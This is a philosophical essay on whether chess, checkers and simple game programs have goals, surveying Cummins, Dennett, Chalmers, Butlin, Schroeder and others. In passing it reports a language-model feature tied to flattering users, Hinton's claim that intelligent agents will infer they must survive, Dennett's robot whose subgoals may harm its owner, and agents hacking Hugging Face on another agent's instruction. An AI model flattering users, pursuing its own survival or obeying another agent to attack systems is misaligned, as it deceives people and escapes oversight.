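Even if the program's text is stored on the computer's disk, Cummins argues that it represents the rule to the interpreter, the separate system that reads and runs the code, and not to CHESS. If an engineer built CHESS directly into circuits, the text would be gone and the play would be the same. CHESS would represent the rule if the rule were among the data that CHESS itself read when working out what to do.

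### Terminal values and mobility

Cummins's conditions are for belief. Wanting needs a slightly different test, because a desire to win doesn't need evidence to support it. But if a program represents a goal, its choice of moves should depend on a state that stands for the outcome.

In the stone game, program B gives a line of play the value +1 if B takes the last stone in it. This rule could be just an instruction that B executes. B's programmer wrote it, as someone wrote the queen rule, and B cannot doubt it or derive it from anything else. If so, the +1 shows only that the programmer wanted B to take the last stone.

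The other reading starts from what happens when B runs. Cummins contrasts the queen rule with an instruction to update the current position whenever the opponent moves. CHESS does not represent that instruction either, but executing it creates a representation of the board. Similarly, when B's search reaches the end of a line, the scoring rule creates a number recording who took the last stone. The search passes this number back, compares it with others and uses the result to choose a move. On this reading, B uses the numbers as representations even though the rule that creates them is only an executed instruction.

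This favours the second reading, although the number taken alone is more like a belief that the line ends in a win. If someone reversed the comparisons, so that B chose its lowest score and assumed that the opponent would choose the highest, the same +1 would mark an outcome that B avoids. The number represents a goal only because B has an instruction to choose the highest score, and B merely executes that instruction. Fodor could accept this, since he thought some rules must be built in. But in his 1988 review, Dennett also asks what Fodor would say about inner states that have meaning and cause behaviour yet are not much like beliefs or desires. B's scores may be states of that kind.

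When a hand-coded chess program's search does not reach mate, the program creates no state that represents a win. One could say that its goal of winning is then dormant, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. Cummins would presumably answer that the program's tendency to create a representation later does not mean it has one now.

Shannon's evaluation function, which gives a tenth of a point for each legal move, can produce the early-queen habit without any rule about queens. Suppose each side has begun by moving its king's pawn forward two squares. If White then brings its queen out to the edge of the board (h5), White would have 39 legal moves on its next turn and Black has 26, so the mobility term is +1.3. If White instead develops the king's knight to its usual square, the counts are 27 and 29, and the term is −0.2. Material and pawn weaknesses are the same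 in both positions. A program that used this formula and looked only one move ahead would therefore rate the queen move 1.5 points higher, which is more than the value of a pawn, and the designer's complaint would apply to it.

One reason to say that such a program wants mobility is that it calculates a number for mobility in every position it scores, and that number affects its choice. It will give up a pawn for eleven extra legal moves even when those moves are useless for winning, because the formula gives extra moves the same value whether or not they help.

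Alternatively, mobility can be treated as a proxy for winning. Programmers reward it because the side with more moves tends to win. When mate comes within range, the king's weight of 200 overrides the mobility term, as one would expect if mobility were only a means. But two separate goals, one much stronger than the other, would produce the same behaviour. The program has a number for mobility and a number for the king, but no state that represents the first as a means to the second. By Cummins's test, the programmer makes the connection between mobility and winning, and the program does not. Shannon can therefore be said to have wanted mobility for the sake of winning, but a program with his formula cannot. A program that tracked how well mobility predicted its results, and lowered the weight where it predicted them poorly, would have a better claim to wanting mobility as a means to winning.

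Program A in the stone game contains even less. It has a state for the remainder it computes, but none that represents the last stone or a multiple of four as a target. On this view, two observers who disagree about which of these A wants are both wrong. The person who wrote A's rule knew why it wins, just as the programmer of CHESS had an opinion about queens. A complete table of perfect moves for every pile would also contain no goal.

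Dennett reaches a different verdict in a thought experiment against Fodor. He imagines that researchers discover all the psychologically real processes in a woman named Mary, and that engineers build a robot, Ruth, whose inner processes copy them. They then build Sally, whose program is equivalent to Ruth's but computes differently. Sally's delays and errors may not match Mary's, but Dennett argues that Sally still shares Mary's beliefs, because ascribing them predicts her actions equally well. Programs A and B resemble Ruth and Sally as long as the rules of the stone game stay fixed. B's moves depended on a state about the last stone and A's did not, but this difference matters only when someone alters B's terminal values.

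### Finding a goal inside a network

A learned network has no line of code that specifies the value of a win. It has weights, which stay fixed during play, and activations, which are numbers it computes from each position. The weights do much the same job as the instructions in CHESS. Chandler notes that many want to exclude such weights from explicit representation because the system cannot reason with the information in them. If a network trained on game records brings its queen out early, the habit may be in its weights without any activation that represents early queen moves.

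To find a goal in such a network, researchers would need to decode from its activations a state that represents an outcome. They would also need to show that later processing uses this state, and that altering it changes the move to one that suits the altered outcome. The philosopher David Chalmers bases his proposals in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on similar conditions. He says most theories of what inner states represent rely on information or use. By the information condition, a state represents something if it reliably varies with that thing, and by the use condition, if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at that thing.

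Chalmers proposes that researchers build a "thought logging" system that would use the computational facts about an AI system to list its beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. His sample log begins "Goal: I win this game of chess." It then lists a judgement, held with 80 percent confidence, that moving the queen to a certain square will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. He expects the project to take decades. The project is a version of a puzzle the philosopher David Lewis set in 1974, which was how to work out a man's beliefs and desires from all the physical facts about him. Researchers can have nearly all the computational facts about a program, though nobody has all the physical facts about a brain.

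The log has to record the kind of attitude as well as its content. A state that means "White wins" might be a goal, a forecast or a supposition, and these have very different effects on play.

Chalmers's closest example to chess is a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play Othello, a board game with black and white tiles. They also trained probes, which are small classifiers, and these could tell from the network's activations what was on a given square, such as a black tile. This alone might be a correlation that the network never used. But when experimenters changed the activations from the pattern for a black tile to that for a white one, the network chose moves that suited a white tile. Chalmers takes this as stronger evidence that the network represents the board. Researchers have since run similar tests on chess networks to see whether they represent moves that come later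 in a line of play.

Chalmers warns that the method does not obviously extend to goals. To train a probe for black tiles, researchers need positions that they know have a black tile on a given square and positions that they know do not. To train one for the goal of winning, they would need cases where they know the network has that goal and cases where they know it does not, but whether it has the goal is what they are trying to find out. They could train one network to win and another to lose, but the labels would then record what each was trained to do, not whether it had the goal. A probe might learn to tell the networks apart by some difference in style.

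Chalmers also discusses a feature that researchers at Anthropic found in one of their language models. The feature is active when the model flatters its user, but he points out that a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, let alone the goal of being sycophantic. Similarly, a feature that is active whenever a chess network brings its queen out early would not show whether the network has a goal of doing so or only a habit.

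Part of this work is easy for AlphaZero's network, because researchers already know that the output v forecasts the result and that altering v can change the move the tree search picks. Like B's scores, v is a forecast that becomes part of a goal through a procedure that people wrote. If the same network plays its most probable move without search, v still contains the forecast but has no effect on the choice. Any goal would then have to be somewhere in the processing that produces the move probabilities. In Ruoss and colleagues' largest network, by contrast, the estimated winning chance after each legal move determines the choice, even without search.

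These conditions are fairly easy to meet. Chalmers himself thinks a thermostat plausibly has a goal, such as a temperature of 70 degrees, in a sense of "goal" that does not require a mind. Its dial stands for a temperature, the switch uses the setting, and turning the dial changes the temperature it maintains. Anyone who finds this too generous needs a further condition, such as Cummins's requirement that reasoning can use the state as a premise. B's scores would then be a doubtful case, because B does little with them except compare them.

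### Wants that people never represent

People would often fail this test too. Dennett's example is the belief that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats. Most adults have believed this for years, but hardly any had the thought before reading his sentence, and it is implausible that their brains had unconsciously worked it out in childhood. Some wants are similar. A chess player wants the pieces to stay where she puts them, though she may never have thought about it.

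Fodor answered that people can derive the fact about zebras from other things they represent when someone asks, and that until they do, it plays no part in causing what they do. The queen example is harder to answer this way, because the habit affects game after game and the program may have no means of deriving a thought about it. Here Fodor has to say that the habit comes from rules the program merely follows.

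But people have habits like this as well. Cummins describes a novice who reasons that an appliance will not start if it is unplugged, and so decides to check the plug, whereas an expert just checks it. If the expert's rule has become a pure instruction, Cummins says, it is no longer knowledge. It is odd to suppose that someone can lose knowledge by practising a skill until it becomes automatic. Cummins does say, however, that the information is still in the system and still explains what the system does, so his disagreement with Dennett is partly about which states should be called beliefs.

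A better defence drops Fodor's demand for sentences in an inner code. Chalmers does not require such a code and allows for states that are more like maps. Dennett rejected an explicit code as the test of whether a state has content, but he too thought that representations might turn out to be necessary for thinking, and remarked that a brain as uniform as jelly could not think. Suppose a friend invites a good chess player to play losing chess, in which each player tries to get rid of all their pieces. She starts offering pieces at once, using what she already knows about how they move. Something in her must have changed to redirect that knowledge, whether or not it resembles a sentence. This supports the idea that her aim of winning was a state that her planning used. A habit that stays the same when the aim changes gives no such support.

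Chandler, by contrast, argues that desires need no inner cause. On this view, a system tacitly desires whatever its behaviour has the function of bringing about, even if no inner state has the function of producing the behaviour for that end. Some fungi, for example, catch roundworms in a loop that tightens when a worm rubs against it, and people readily say that the fungus wants to eat the worm. The ethologist David McFarland held that an animal wants something only if it contains a representation of a goal that helps to control its behaviour. Dennett urged him to attribute wants more liberally.

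On Chandler's account, the program in Dennett's story tacitly wants its queen out early, which assumes that someone designed it to bring the queen out. But in the case from Cummins that Chandler uses as an illustration, early queen moves were a side effect of scoring the programmer wrote for later in the game. A side effect is not a function, so by Chandler's own definition that program has no such desire. A program whose author wrote a rule to bring the queen out early would have the desire, even if both programs played the same games.

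## The view that a program's goal depends on how its behaviour was produced

Chandler argues that what a program wants depends partly on what its author meant it to do. Several philosophers have built more general theories on the idea that what a state is for depends on how it came to exist. They mostly look for origins that involve no author, such as natural selection and learning.

A bird's heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright explained the difference in terms of history. On his analysis, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z and Z is also a result of X's being there. Pumping is the heart's function because it explains why birds have hearts and results from their having them.

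Wright later conceded that this formula counts too many things as functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a man who cannot let go of an electrified pole. His grip persists because it lets current run through him, but conducting current is not its function. Ruth Millikan and others therefore require that functions come from a process of selection. On their view, a bird's heart has the function of pumping because pumping helped the bird's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so caused hearts to persist.

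A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, which is why we can say that it is failing. Goals are similar, since a player who wants to win and loses has failed at something. David Papineau applies the idea to desires, holding that a desire is for the effect that led past selection to favour it. A desire is for food, for example, if selection favoured it because it got people fed. He and several others also count learning as a kind of selection, so the relevant history can take place within one lifetime.

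### How learning gives a state its job

Fred Dretske made learning the central requirement. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) illustrates Dretske's account with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state whenever a red pellet is in view, but at first this state has no particular connection with pecking. The bird pecks at various things and finds the red pellets tasty. A connection then forms between the state and pecking, partly because the state occurs when red pellets are in view. The state thereby acquires the function of indicating red pellets, and Dretske was willing to say that the bird then pecks because it thinks a red pellet is there.

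Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes that explain why moving the mouse has that effect. In a chess game, the opponent's move triggers the program's reply, and whatever shaped the program explains why it replies that way.

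Dennett objected that programming can be a structuring cause too, so it is not obvious why only learning should give a state its function. One answer is that without the learning requirement, thermostats would count as agents, and so would a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying on its own and suggests adding that an agent must be somewhat independent of its designer's knowledge.

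Shannon's chess formula shows what that might mean. Mobility affects his program's choices because Shannon believed that it was correlated with winning, and the formula would have included the term even if he had been wrong. In the bird, the connection formed because the state really was correlated with tasty pellets, and it didn't depend on anyone's beliefs.

### Desire as what a system treats as a reward

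The philosopher Timothy Schroeder, later working with Nomy Arpaly, ties desire to one kind of learning. On their theory, to desire P for its own sake is "to constitute P as a reward" (quoted in Pober 2024, *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*). P is a reward in this sense if representing it as having come about sets off a learning signal. The signal depends on the difference between the reward the system expected and the reward it received, and it makes the preceding behaviour more or less likely in future. In one of their examples, a novice dancer takes a step and his partner smiles. If the smile sets off a positive signal, he desires the smile, or something it stands for, such as her approval.

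This theory separates desires from mere dispositions to act. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man, now known as Radioman, who turns on every radio he finds but gets no pleasure from doing so and can give no reason for it. Anyone who defines desire as a disposition to act has to say that he wants the radios on. Arpaly and Schroeder do not have to say this, because being disposed to turn radios on does not make a playing radio a reward for him. A chess program trained on game records resembles Radioman because it may be disposed to make winning moves but has never learned from winning.

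In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan applies the theory to actor-critic programs, in which one part chooses actions while another predicts rewards and supplies the learning signal. Tan concludes that such programs can plausibly have desires, since the theory requires neither consciousness nor pleasure. As evidence that reward can occur without pleasure in people, Tan cites an experiment in which heroin addicts pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes to get a dose of morphine that they rated worthless.

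A review of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews identifies a weak point in the argument for the theory. Schroeder argues that a reward is something one desires, that learning theory reveals what rewards are, and that it therefore reveals what desires are. The argument fails if "reward" changes meaning between the premises. In ordinary speech a reward is something people get for merit or effort, whereas psychologists use the word for anything that reinforces behaviour. The risk of confusing meanings is greater with programs, because engineers call a number a reward only by convention.

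### Butlin's argument for artificial agents

Butlin thinks Dretske's requirements are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories by comparing its answers with the correct labels. Through this training, an internal pattern came to cause the answer "panda" because the pattern was correlated with pictures of pandas. AlexNet's answers therefore count as actions under Dretske's requirements, although AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue anything. Butlin thinks this is because its answers don't affect which picture comes next, so it cannot learn to do one thing for the sake of something later.

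In reinforcement learning, the program receives a number, the reward, after each action, and its actions affect the situations it meets next. Nobody tells it which action was correct. One method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. It adjusts this estimate in the direction of the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the next situation, and γ discounts later rewards.

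Suppose program D learns the game of stones with a reward of +1 for taking the last stone. It starts with every estimate at zero, does not discount later rewards, and corrects half of each error. With three stones left, it happens to take all three. The error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so its estimate for that move rises to 0.5. In a later game it takes two stones from six, and the opponent takes one, which leaves three. D has received no reward yet, but the error is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so its estimate for taking two from six rises to 0.25. D has begun to favour this move because of what it leads to, whereas program C learned the same move because it was in the records.

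Butlin's "instrumental view" makes this difference decisive. It requires an agent to produce some of its outputs selectively, as a result of a process that includes learning and uses information about how outputs affect later inputs. The process must also have the function of promoting a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes, such as games. When these conditions hold, Butlin attributes a goal to the whole system as well as functions to its parts, though he does not mean that the system has the goal in mind, as a person might. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that systems which also search forward with a model of their environment can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons.

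One could instead judge a system by how it works now and ignore how it learned. Butlin replies that this makes it hard to distinguish AlexNet, which classifies images, from DQN, which learned to play Atari games from the score. Neither reasons much before it produces an output, yet they produce their outputs for very different reasons. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a system must reason before it acts to have a goal. It is less effective against Dennett, or Yudkowsky and Soares, who can distinguish the two by what they do now, since only DQN steers towards an outcome, a high score in the game.

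### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) described a program that searched and scored positions much as Shannon had proposed, but adjusted most of the weights itself. Samuel gave it a list of 38 features of a position, and it used 16 at a time. After each move, it compared its earlier score for the previous position with the one its search now returned. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low, so the program shifted weight towards the features that had counted in its favour.

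Wins and losses had a more limited role. A version called Alpha adjusted its weights as it played against a version called Beta, whose weights were fixed during each game. If Alpha won, or was ahead when the game stopped, Beta adopted Alpha's scoring system. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark, and three black marks usually led to a drastic change in its weights.

Samuel's checkers program could not change the term in its scoring formula for having more pieces than the opponent. Samuel described this term as in effect "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". If he had reversed its sign, the program would have learned to play give-away checkers better and better. Samuel therefore decided what counted as an advantage, and the program learned which positions tended to lead to it.

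Samuel also had to program the machine to make progress towards a win. An early version of the program stored positions with their scores. With two kings against one, almost every position was winning, so every move seemed to lead to a win and the program had no basis for choosing the moves that made progress. Samuel solved this by shrinking scores slightly for each move of delay, which made the program choose quick wins and slow losses.

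### How the theories judge four kinds of program

The table applies the theories to Samuel's program and to three kinds of program discussed earlier in the report. None of these philosophers drew up such a table, and some entries are open to dispute.

| Program | Selected function | Dretske's learned jobs | Reward theory of desire | Instrumental view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hand-coded search | Winning, but only through its makers' purposes | None | No desire | No goal |
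| Samuel's program | Getting ahead and winning | Features come to indicate later gains | Perhaps a desire for higher scores, mainly from extra pieces | Probably a goal, part pieces and part wins |
| Record-trained | Matching the records | Inner states come to indicate what goes with each recorded move | No desire | No goal |
| Outcome-trained | Winning | Inner states come to indicate good prospects | A desire to win, at least during training | Winning |

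Wright meant his formula to cover artefacts. Programmers keep a search procedure because it wins games, so by his formula winning is the procedure's function. But they keep it for their own purposes, so the program has at most a goal derived from theirs. Butlin argues that such a program is not an agent, because it learns nothing and plans with a model that someone gave it.

If a program trained to match game records repeats a blunder from those records, it has done what its training selected it to do, whereas a program trained on game outcomes would have failed by the standard of its training if it made the same blunder. On a history-based theory, the record-trained program therefore has at most the aim of matching the records. Butlin would not call even that a goal, since the program never learned to make one move for the sake of a later one. He says the same of language models trained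 only to predict text. When such a model plays chess, its moves affect the positions it meets later, but during training its outputs never affected its later inputs.

AlphaZero fits the last row less well than D does, because its network, taken alone, was selected for accurately predicting the results of games and of the program's own searches. If anything has the aim of winning, it is the whole program, including the search, because the results of its games led to changes that made it win more.

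Modern Stockfish is harder to classify. It learned to evaluate positions by predicting scores, which is not reinforcement learning, but its search compares the consequences of moves. Butlin allows that a chatbot trained to predict dialogue could act instrumentally if it could also evaluate future states of the conversation and use both abilities to choose replies. Stockfish might be an agent by that standard, but not if the learning itself has to be sensitive to consequences.

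On this view, a program can also improve at a game while there is less reason to say it wants to win. Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), reported that his program played much better after several changes, including an improved method of learning from book games. The more a program learns from such games, the more reason there is to say that it aims to match the recorded moves rather than to win.

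### Identical programs with different histories

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, a being formed by a chance collision of particles and physically identical to Davidson. Swampman would talk as Davidson did, and Davidson's friends would notice no difference. But if beliefs and desires depend on a history of selection or learning, Swampman has none, which many people find hard to accept.

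Two identical programs can have different histories. Suppose an engineer saves every position, search result and game result from AlphaZero's training, then trains a second network on these files, starting from the same random weights and using the same data in the same order. If the arithmetic repeats exactly, the two networks will match at every step of training. Yet the second network has never played a game, and its outputs have never affected its training data.

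Butlin argues that systems trained to copy a reinforcement learner are not agents, because the value of consequences affected only how their training data was made. On this view, the first network would give a program the goal of winning and the second would not, even though training adjusted both in exactly the same way. Butlin could reply that the first network would have met different positions if it had favoured different moves, while the second would have received the same files regardless. This is a real difference in how they learned, but it is not present in the finished networks.

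Butlin accepts that Swampman, likewise, would not immediately be an agent. Millikan and Karen Neander, another philosopher who defends selected functions, compare the case to a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. That liquid would not be water, and something just like a desire might similarly not be a desire.

Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard assembling a copy of his old car, identical except that the needle of its "gas gauge" does not move with the fuel level. The gauge is not malfunctioning, even if we might call it broken, because nothing ever gave it the function of measuring fuel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one could agree about the car and still hold that Swampman has desires, since he might well have conscious experiences. That objection is weaker for chess programs, because few people start out convinced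 that such programs have experiences.

Another reply, suggested in the forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, is that Swampman would soon acquire a suitable history by learning from his surroundings. This would not help a chess program whose weights never change again. The post also considers saying that a thing has a goal if its structure is well explained as optimised, whatever its origin, just as a grandmaster's moves are "well-explained by the desire to win". The two identical networks would then either both have the goal or both lack it. However, this gives up the claim that history matters and comes close to Dennett's view.

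Fodor argued that science should classify things by what they can cause, which would also put identical networks in the same class. Defenders of selected functions answer that biologists do not classify kidneys this way, because they still count a failed kidney as a kidney even though it can no longer filter blood.

### Programs that have stopped learning

Engineers often stop updating a program's weights before it plays competitively. Butlin thinks such a program is still an agent, because its moves result from the right kind of learning. He also thinks a program becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does.

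The reward theory gives nearly the opposite answer. On Schroeder's account, a system has a lasting desire for something if it is organised so that representing that thing would help to produce a learning signal. An untrained program that moves at random may already meet this condition for wins, much like the child who wants to win but plays badly. When the engineers switch off learning, the program loses the desire on this account, even though it plays exactly as before. Yet a person who could no longer learn from rewards but still planned carefully to win would surely still want to win.

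Pober's revision of the theory may help. He identifies desiring something with expecting it to be rewarding, whereas Arpaly and Schroeder identify it with how one responds to getting it. His example is Marge, who expects to hate frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. The original theory seems to imply that she desired them before the first bite. On Pober's version, an untrained AlphaZero would not yet want to win, because it has not learned to expect reward from anything. A fully trained one still predicts results, although it no longer uses those predictions to learn.

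### Rewards and what the trained program pursues

Training on wins keeps behaviour that led to wins, but does not guarantee that the program pursues winning. The philosopher Paul Pietroski made a similar point with imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation lets some kimu respond to red, which they enjoy, so each morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the inner state that sends them uphill represents the absence of snorf. Pietroski thinks they simply like red and would eagerly join a crowd of snorf around a red flag.

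Program D raises the same problem. Its training favoured moves that left a multiple of four stones. These moves led to D taking the last stone, which produced a reward of +1. A history of selection can rule out side effects, such as the thumping of the heart, but all three of these results helped to preserve D's moves. We cannot tell from this history alone which of them is D's goal.

Millikan accepts what her theory implies about the kimu, but Neander holds that a perceptual state represents what it was selected to respond to. For the kimu this is red, since they cannot detect an absence of snorf. For D, a similar rule would favour the number of stones in the pile over a win several moves away.

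Butlin's answer is different because he treats a goal as a standard set by training. A program that does something else in new conditions is failing to achieve its goal, and need not have acquired another one. A drawback is that knowing the goal may no longer help anyone predict what the program will do. Suppose the rules change so that whoever takes the last stone loses, and the engineers reverse D's reward. If D is still learning, it can find the new winning moves by trial and error. If its weights are fixed, it will go on taking the last stone, just as C does. On Butlin's account, D would then still have the goal of getting the old reward, while C, which loses the same games with the same moves, would have no goal.

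## The view that game-playing programs want nothing

Dennett, Fodor and Butlin disagree about which programs have goals, but each sets a condition that some program might meet. Other writers hold that no game-playing program wants anything, however it plays and however it came to play that way. Some say the goal of winning belongs to the people who make or use the program. Others say that nothing matters to a program, or that words like "want" obscure how it works. These are separate arguments, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

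### Whose goal winning is

An encyclopedia is about its subjects only because people write and read it. The philosopher John Searle contrasts this borrowed meaning with the intrinsic meaning of a person's thoughts, which does not depend on how anyone else uses them. He also thinks people often speak as if a thing had thoughts or aims when it has none, as when they say that a river wants to reach the sea.

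On this view, a chess program has at most a derived goal, which it has only because its makers or users have a purpose for it. Dennett (1988) sets out the view in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* before attacking it. As he describes it, a chess computer has the "artificial, derived" goal of defeating its opponent, and perhaps of tricking us. Its states are about the board, but it is still our tool or toy, and their meaning comes from us. Dennett calls this a persuasive theme but "not really an argument".

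Fodor accepted this view for at least some artefacts. Dennett once suggested discussing a vending machine that takes a worthless slug for a coin. Fodor replied that the case was irrelevant, because Searle was right that artefacts like that have only derived intentionality ("intentionality" means being about something). So Fodor might have denied that a chess program's goal was its own, even though its search seems to supply the inner representations he asked for.

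Dennett discussed a machine that accepts American quarters and is shipped by its owners to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size, weight and metal. Nothing inside the machine changes, but the state that used to mean "quarter" now means "quarter-balboa", and an American quarter now counts as a slug. A chess program's purpose can change in the same way. Someone who runs Stockfish to annotate a finished game has no opponent to defeat, though the program scores each position just as it would in a match. If the program's goal is its user's purpose, its goal is now to explain a game. People who believe in derived goals can accept this, since they think it is only a question of how to talk about a tool. But if a program's goal can change while every move stays the same, knowing the goal doesn't help predict the moves.

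Dennett's main reply is a thought experiment in which someone who wants to see the year 2401 builds a robot to carry their hibernating body until then. The owner will be unconscious, so the robot has to make its own plans, find energy and perhaps form alliances with other robots. It works out secondary goals that may occupy it for a century, and some may harm the owner, for instance if another robot persuades it to serve a different cause. Anyone who thinks artefacts have only derived goals has to say that the robot merely acts as if it were deciding and planning. But the biologist Richard Dawkins described people much like this robot, as survival machines for their genes. Dennett argues that if the robot's goals are derived from its owner's, then ours are derived from natural selection. He concludes that a goal can be both derived and real.

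One weak point is that natural selection has no purposes in the ordinary sense, whereas the programmer who wrote a chess program wanted it to win. Dennett grants that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but argues that it still selects things for reasons, as it selected hearts for pumping. A critic may find this use of "reasons" too loose and insist that human goals are not derived from anything.

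Even then, having a maker with a purpose is a poor test of whether a goal is one's own. Parents may teach their daughter chess because they want a champion in the family, and she may come to want to win as much as any other player. If a program is different from her, the difference must be something it lacks now. Dennett's reply does not show that chess programs want to win as she does. His robot forms plans that its owner never thought of, while program A in the game of stones only calculates a remainder.

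Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls it an "old reflex" to say that goals belong solely to the human operator. Levine thinks this is right for calculators and compilers but not for AI agents. In a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, hundreds of agents got their goal, hacking the site, from another AI agent rather than a person. Levine holds that agency comes in degrees, and places a chess engine, which plans many moves ahead to reach checkmate, between a thermostat and a human, who chooses and revises goals. The Hugging Face example is weak evidence that a chess engine has goals of its own, though, because people chose checkmate for it.

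### Whether anything matters to the program

The philosopher John Haugeland wrote that computers "don't give a damn". Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes on his essay "Understanding Natural Language", shows that he was writing about language. In one of his examples, a dog frightened a friend's pet rat, which ran up the leg of her jeans. She very sheepishly let her jeans down in public to pull the rat out. German has different words for "sheepish" depending on whether it means simple, stupid or bashful, and Haugeland thought a translator could choose correctly only by seeing that the incident was embarrassing. Recognizing embarrassment takes a sense of oneself as something that events can diminish, which computers do not have.

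Haugeland was arguing that a machine without a self would fail at the task. This does not carry over to chess, which Deep Blue played very well. But one can also read him as saying what understanding is, regardless of what a machine can do without it. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, applies this second reading to current language models, arguing that understanding requires care and the capacity to take responsibility. A similar argument about wanting would be that a player wants to win only if losing would be bad for that player. It is hard to see how losing to Kasparov in 1996 was bad for Deep Blue, though it was presumably bad for its engineers.

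Some researchers think that things matter to a being because it is alive. Quanta Magazine's April 2026 essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* describes their reasoning. A living cell continually makes its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. It has to let nutrients in without falling apart, so some things are good for it and others bad. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo says that an AI would care about its survival only if it had a body, not necessarily a human-looking one, whose parts depended on one another and on the outside world, with no guarantee that they would hold together.

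A chess program does not have to maintain itself. Checkmate does not damage it, and its power supply does not depend on whether it wins. AlphaZero in training was slightly closer to Di Paolo's description, because the results of its games changed the network that played the next ones. But a network that lost every game would have been no more likely to break down than one that won.

Di Paolo does not rule out a machine that cares. He imagines a robot that loses its skills if it doesn't use them but may overheat if it does, so it has to balance the two needs. If asked to do a job, it might suggest waiting until tomorrow. Such a robot could put off a game of chess, which no ordinary chess program does. But caring about its temperature would not give it any interest in winning.

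Defenders of minimal goals can grant nearly all of this. If "want" means only steering towards an outcome, as it does for Yudkowsky and Soares, a program can want to win without feeling anything or having a stake in the result. Defenders can also point out that people want things that have no bearing on their survival; a dying player, for example, may badly want to win one last game. Di Paolo could answer that such wants arise only in beings that already care about staying alive. That may be true of every creature we know of, but he would need a further argument to show that nothing else could have a goal.

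In the same essay, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton reverses Di Paolo's order, in which caring about existence has to come before having goals. He told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Hinton assumes that a goal people give a system becomes the system's own, which Searle and Di Paolo would dispute.

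### Goal words as metaphor

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned his colleagues against naming parts of their programs after mental powers, and called such names "wishful mnemonics". The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) gives a longer version of the passage, in which his examples include "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". McDermott wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question, and may mislead himself most of all. He suggested that the researcher call it "G0034" instead and see whether he can convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) treats wishful mnemonics as one of four fallacies that make AI researchers overconfident.

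We can apply McDermott's test to Program B in the game of stones. Suppose its author called the +1 for taking the last stone "WIN" and the rule that picks the highest score "WANT". If we rename them G0034 and G0035, B still has a number that marks one outcome and a rule that picks moves leading to it, and reversing the sign of the number still reverses the play. One could therefore argue that the number and the rule together do part of the job of wanting. The king-safety term in a chess program does less well on this test. It subtracts a fraction of a point for each attacked square, and if it had a neutral name, nobody would think to call it fear.

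Some commentators on Deep Blue's victory in 1997 went much further than McDermott. A writer in Prospect called the praise for the machine superstition and said the machine deserved human attributes no more than "a storm cloud or a chainsaw". The writer held that Deep Blue "was not a player" and that only people made moves, yet credited it with reliably generating "the least bad next move". A move that is bad for one side is good for the other, so this description implies that the machine's moves favour a side. Someone who says the machine has a goal may mean only that its moves favour a side.

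Jaron Lanier, in *Why the Deep Blues?*, objected on practical grounds. He wrote that the victory belonged to the programmers and that Kasparov had seen a "sinister stone face" where there was nothing. He worried that people who believe a computer is intelligent will change themselves to suit it instead of demanding a better computer. His worry is a reason to be careful about what we tell users, but it has little bearing on whether Deep Blue had a goal.

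McDermott (1997) disagreed with the deflationists, and in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* he called the machine "a little bit" intelligent, though he faulted it for its narrowness. He rejected the argument that it could not be intelligent because it searched blindly. Any real explanation of intelligence, he wrote, has to explain it by smaller steps that are not intelligent, and neurons' steps are as blind as Deep Blue's. He compared denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess to denying that an airplane flies because it does not flap its wings. The philosopher Tim van Gelder (1997) took a similar position in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*. He defined intelligence as working out what to do to achieve one's goals in some domain, and said that Deep Blue had it for chess. This assumes that Deep Blue had goals, so it cannot persuade anyone who doubts that.

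Lance Fortnow's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, repeats the complaint about metaphor. Fortnow, a computer scientist, thinks of a computer as a Turing machine, an abstract device that reads input, uses memory and produces output according to simple instructions. It has no wants, he writes, because "all it does is follow its instructions". Such a machine can still be too complex to understand. By Rice's theorem, no general method can determine from a program's code what its output will be like. But Fortnow argues that even if we don't understand a program, that isn't evidence that it has desires.

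This is a fair criticism of anyone who infers a goal from complexity, and complexity was part of Dennett's case for the intentional stance. The criticism does not affect the case for program B, which anyone can work through by hand.

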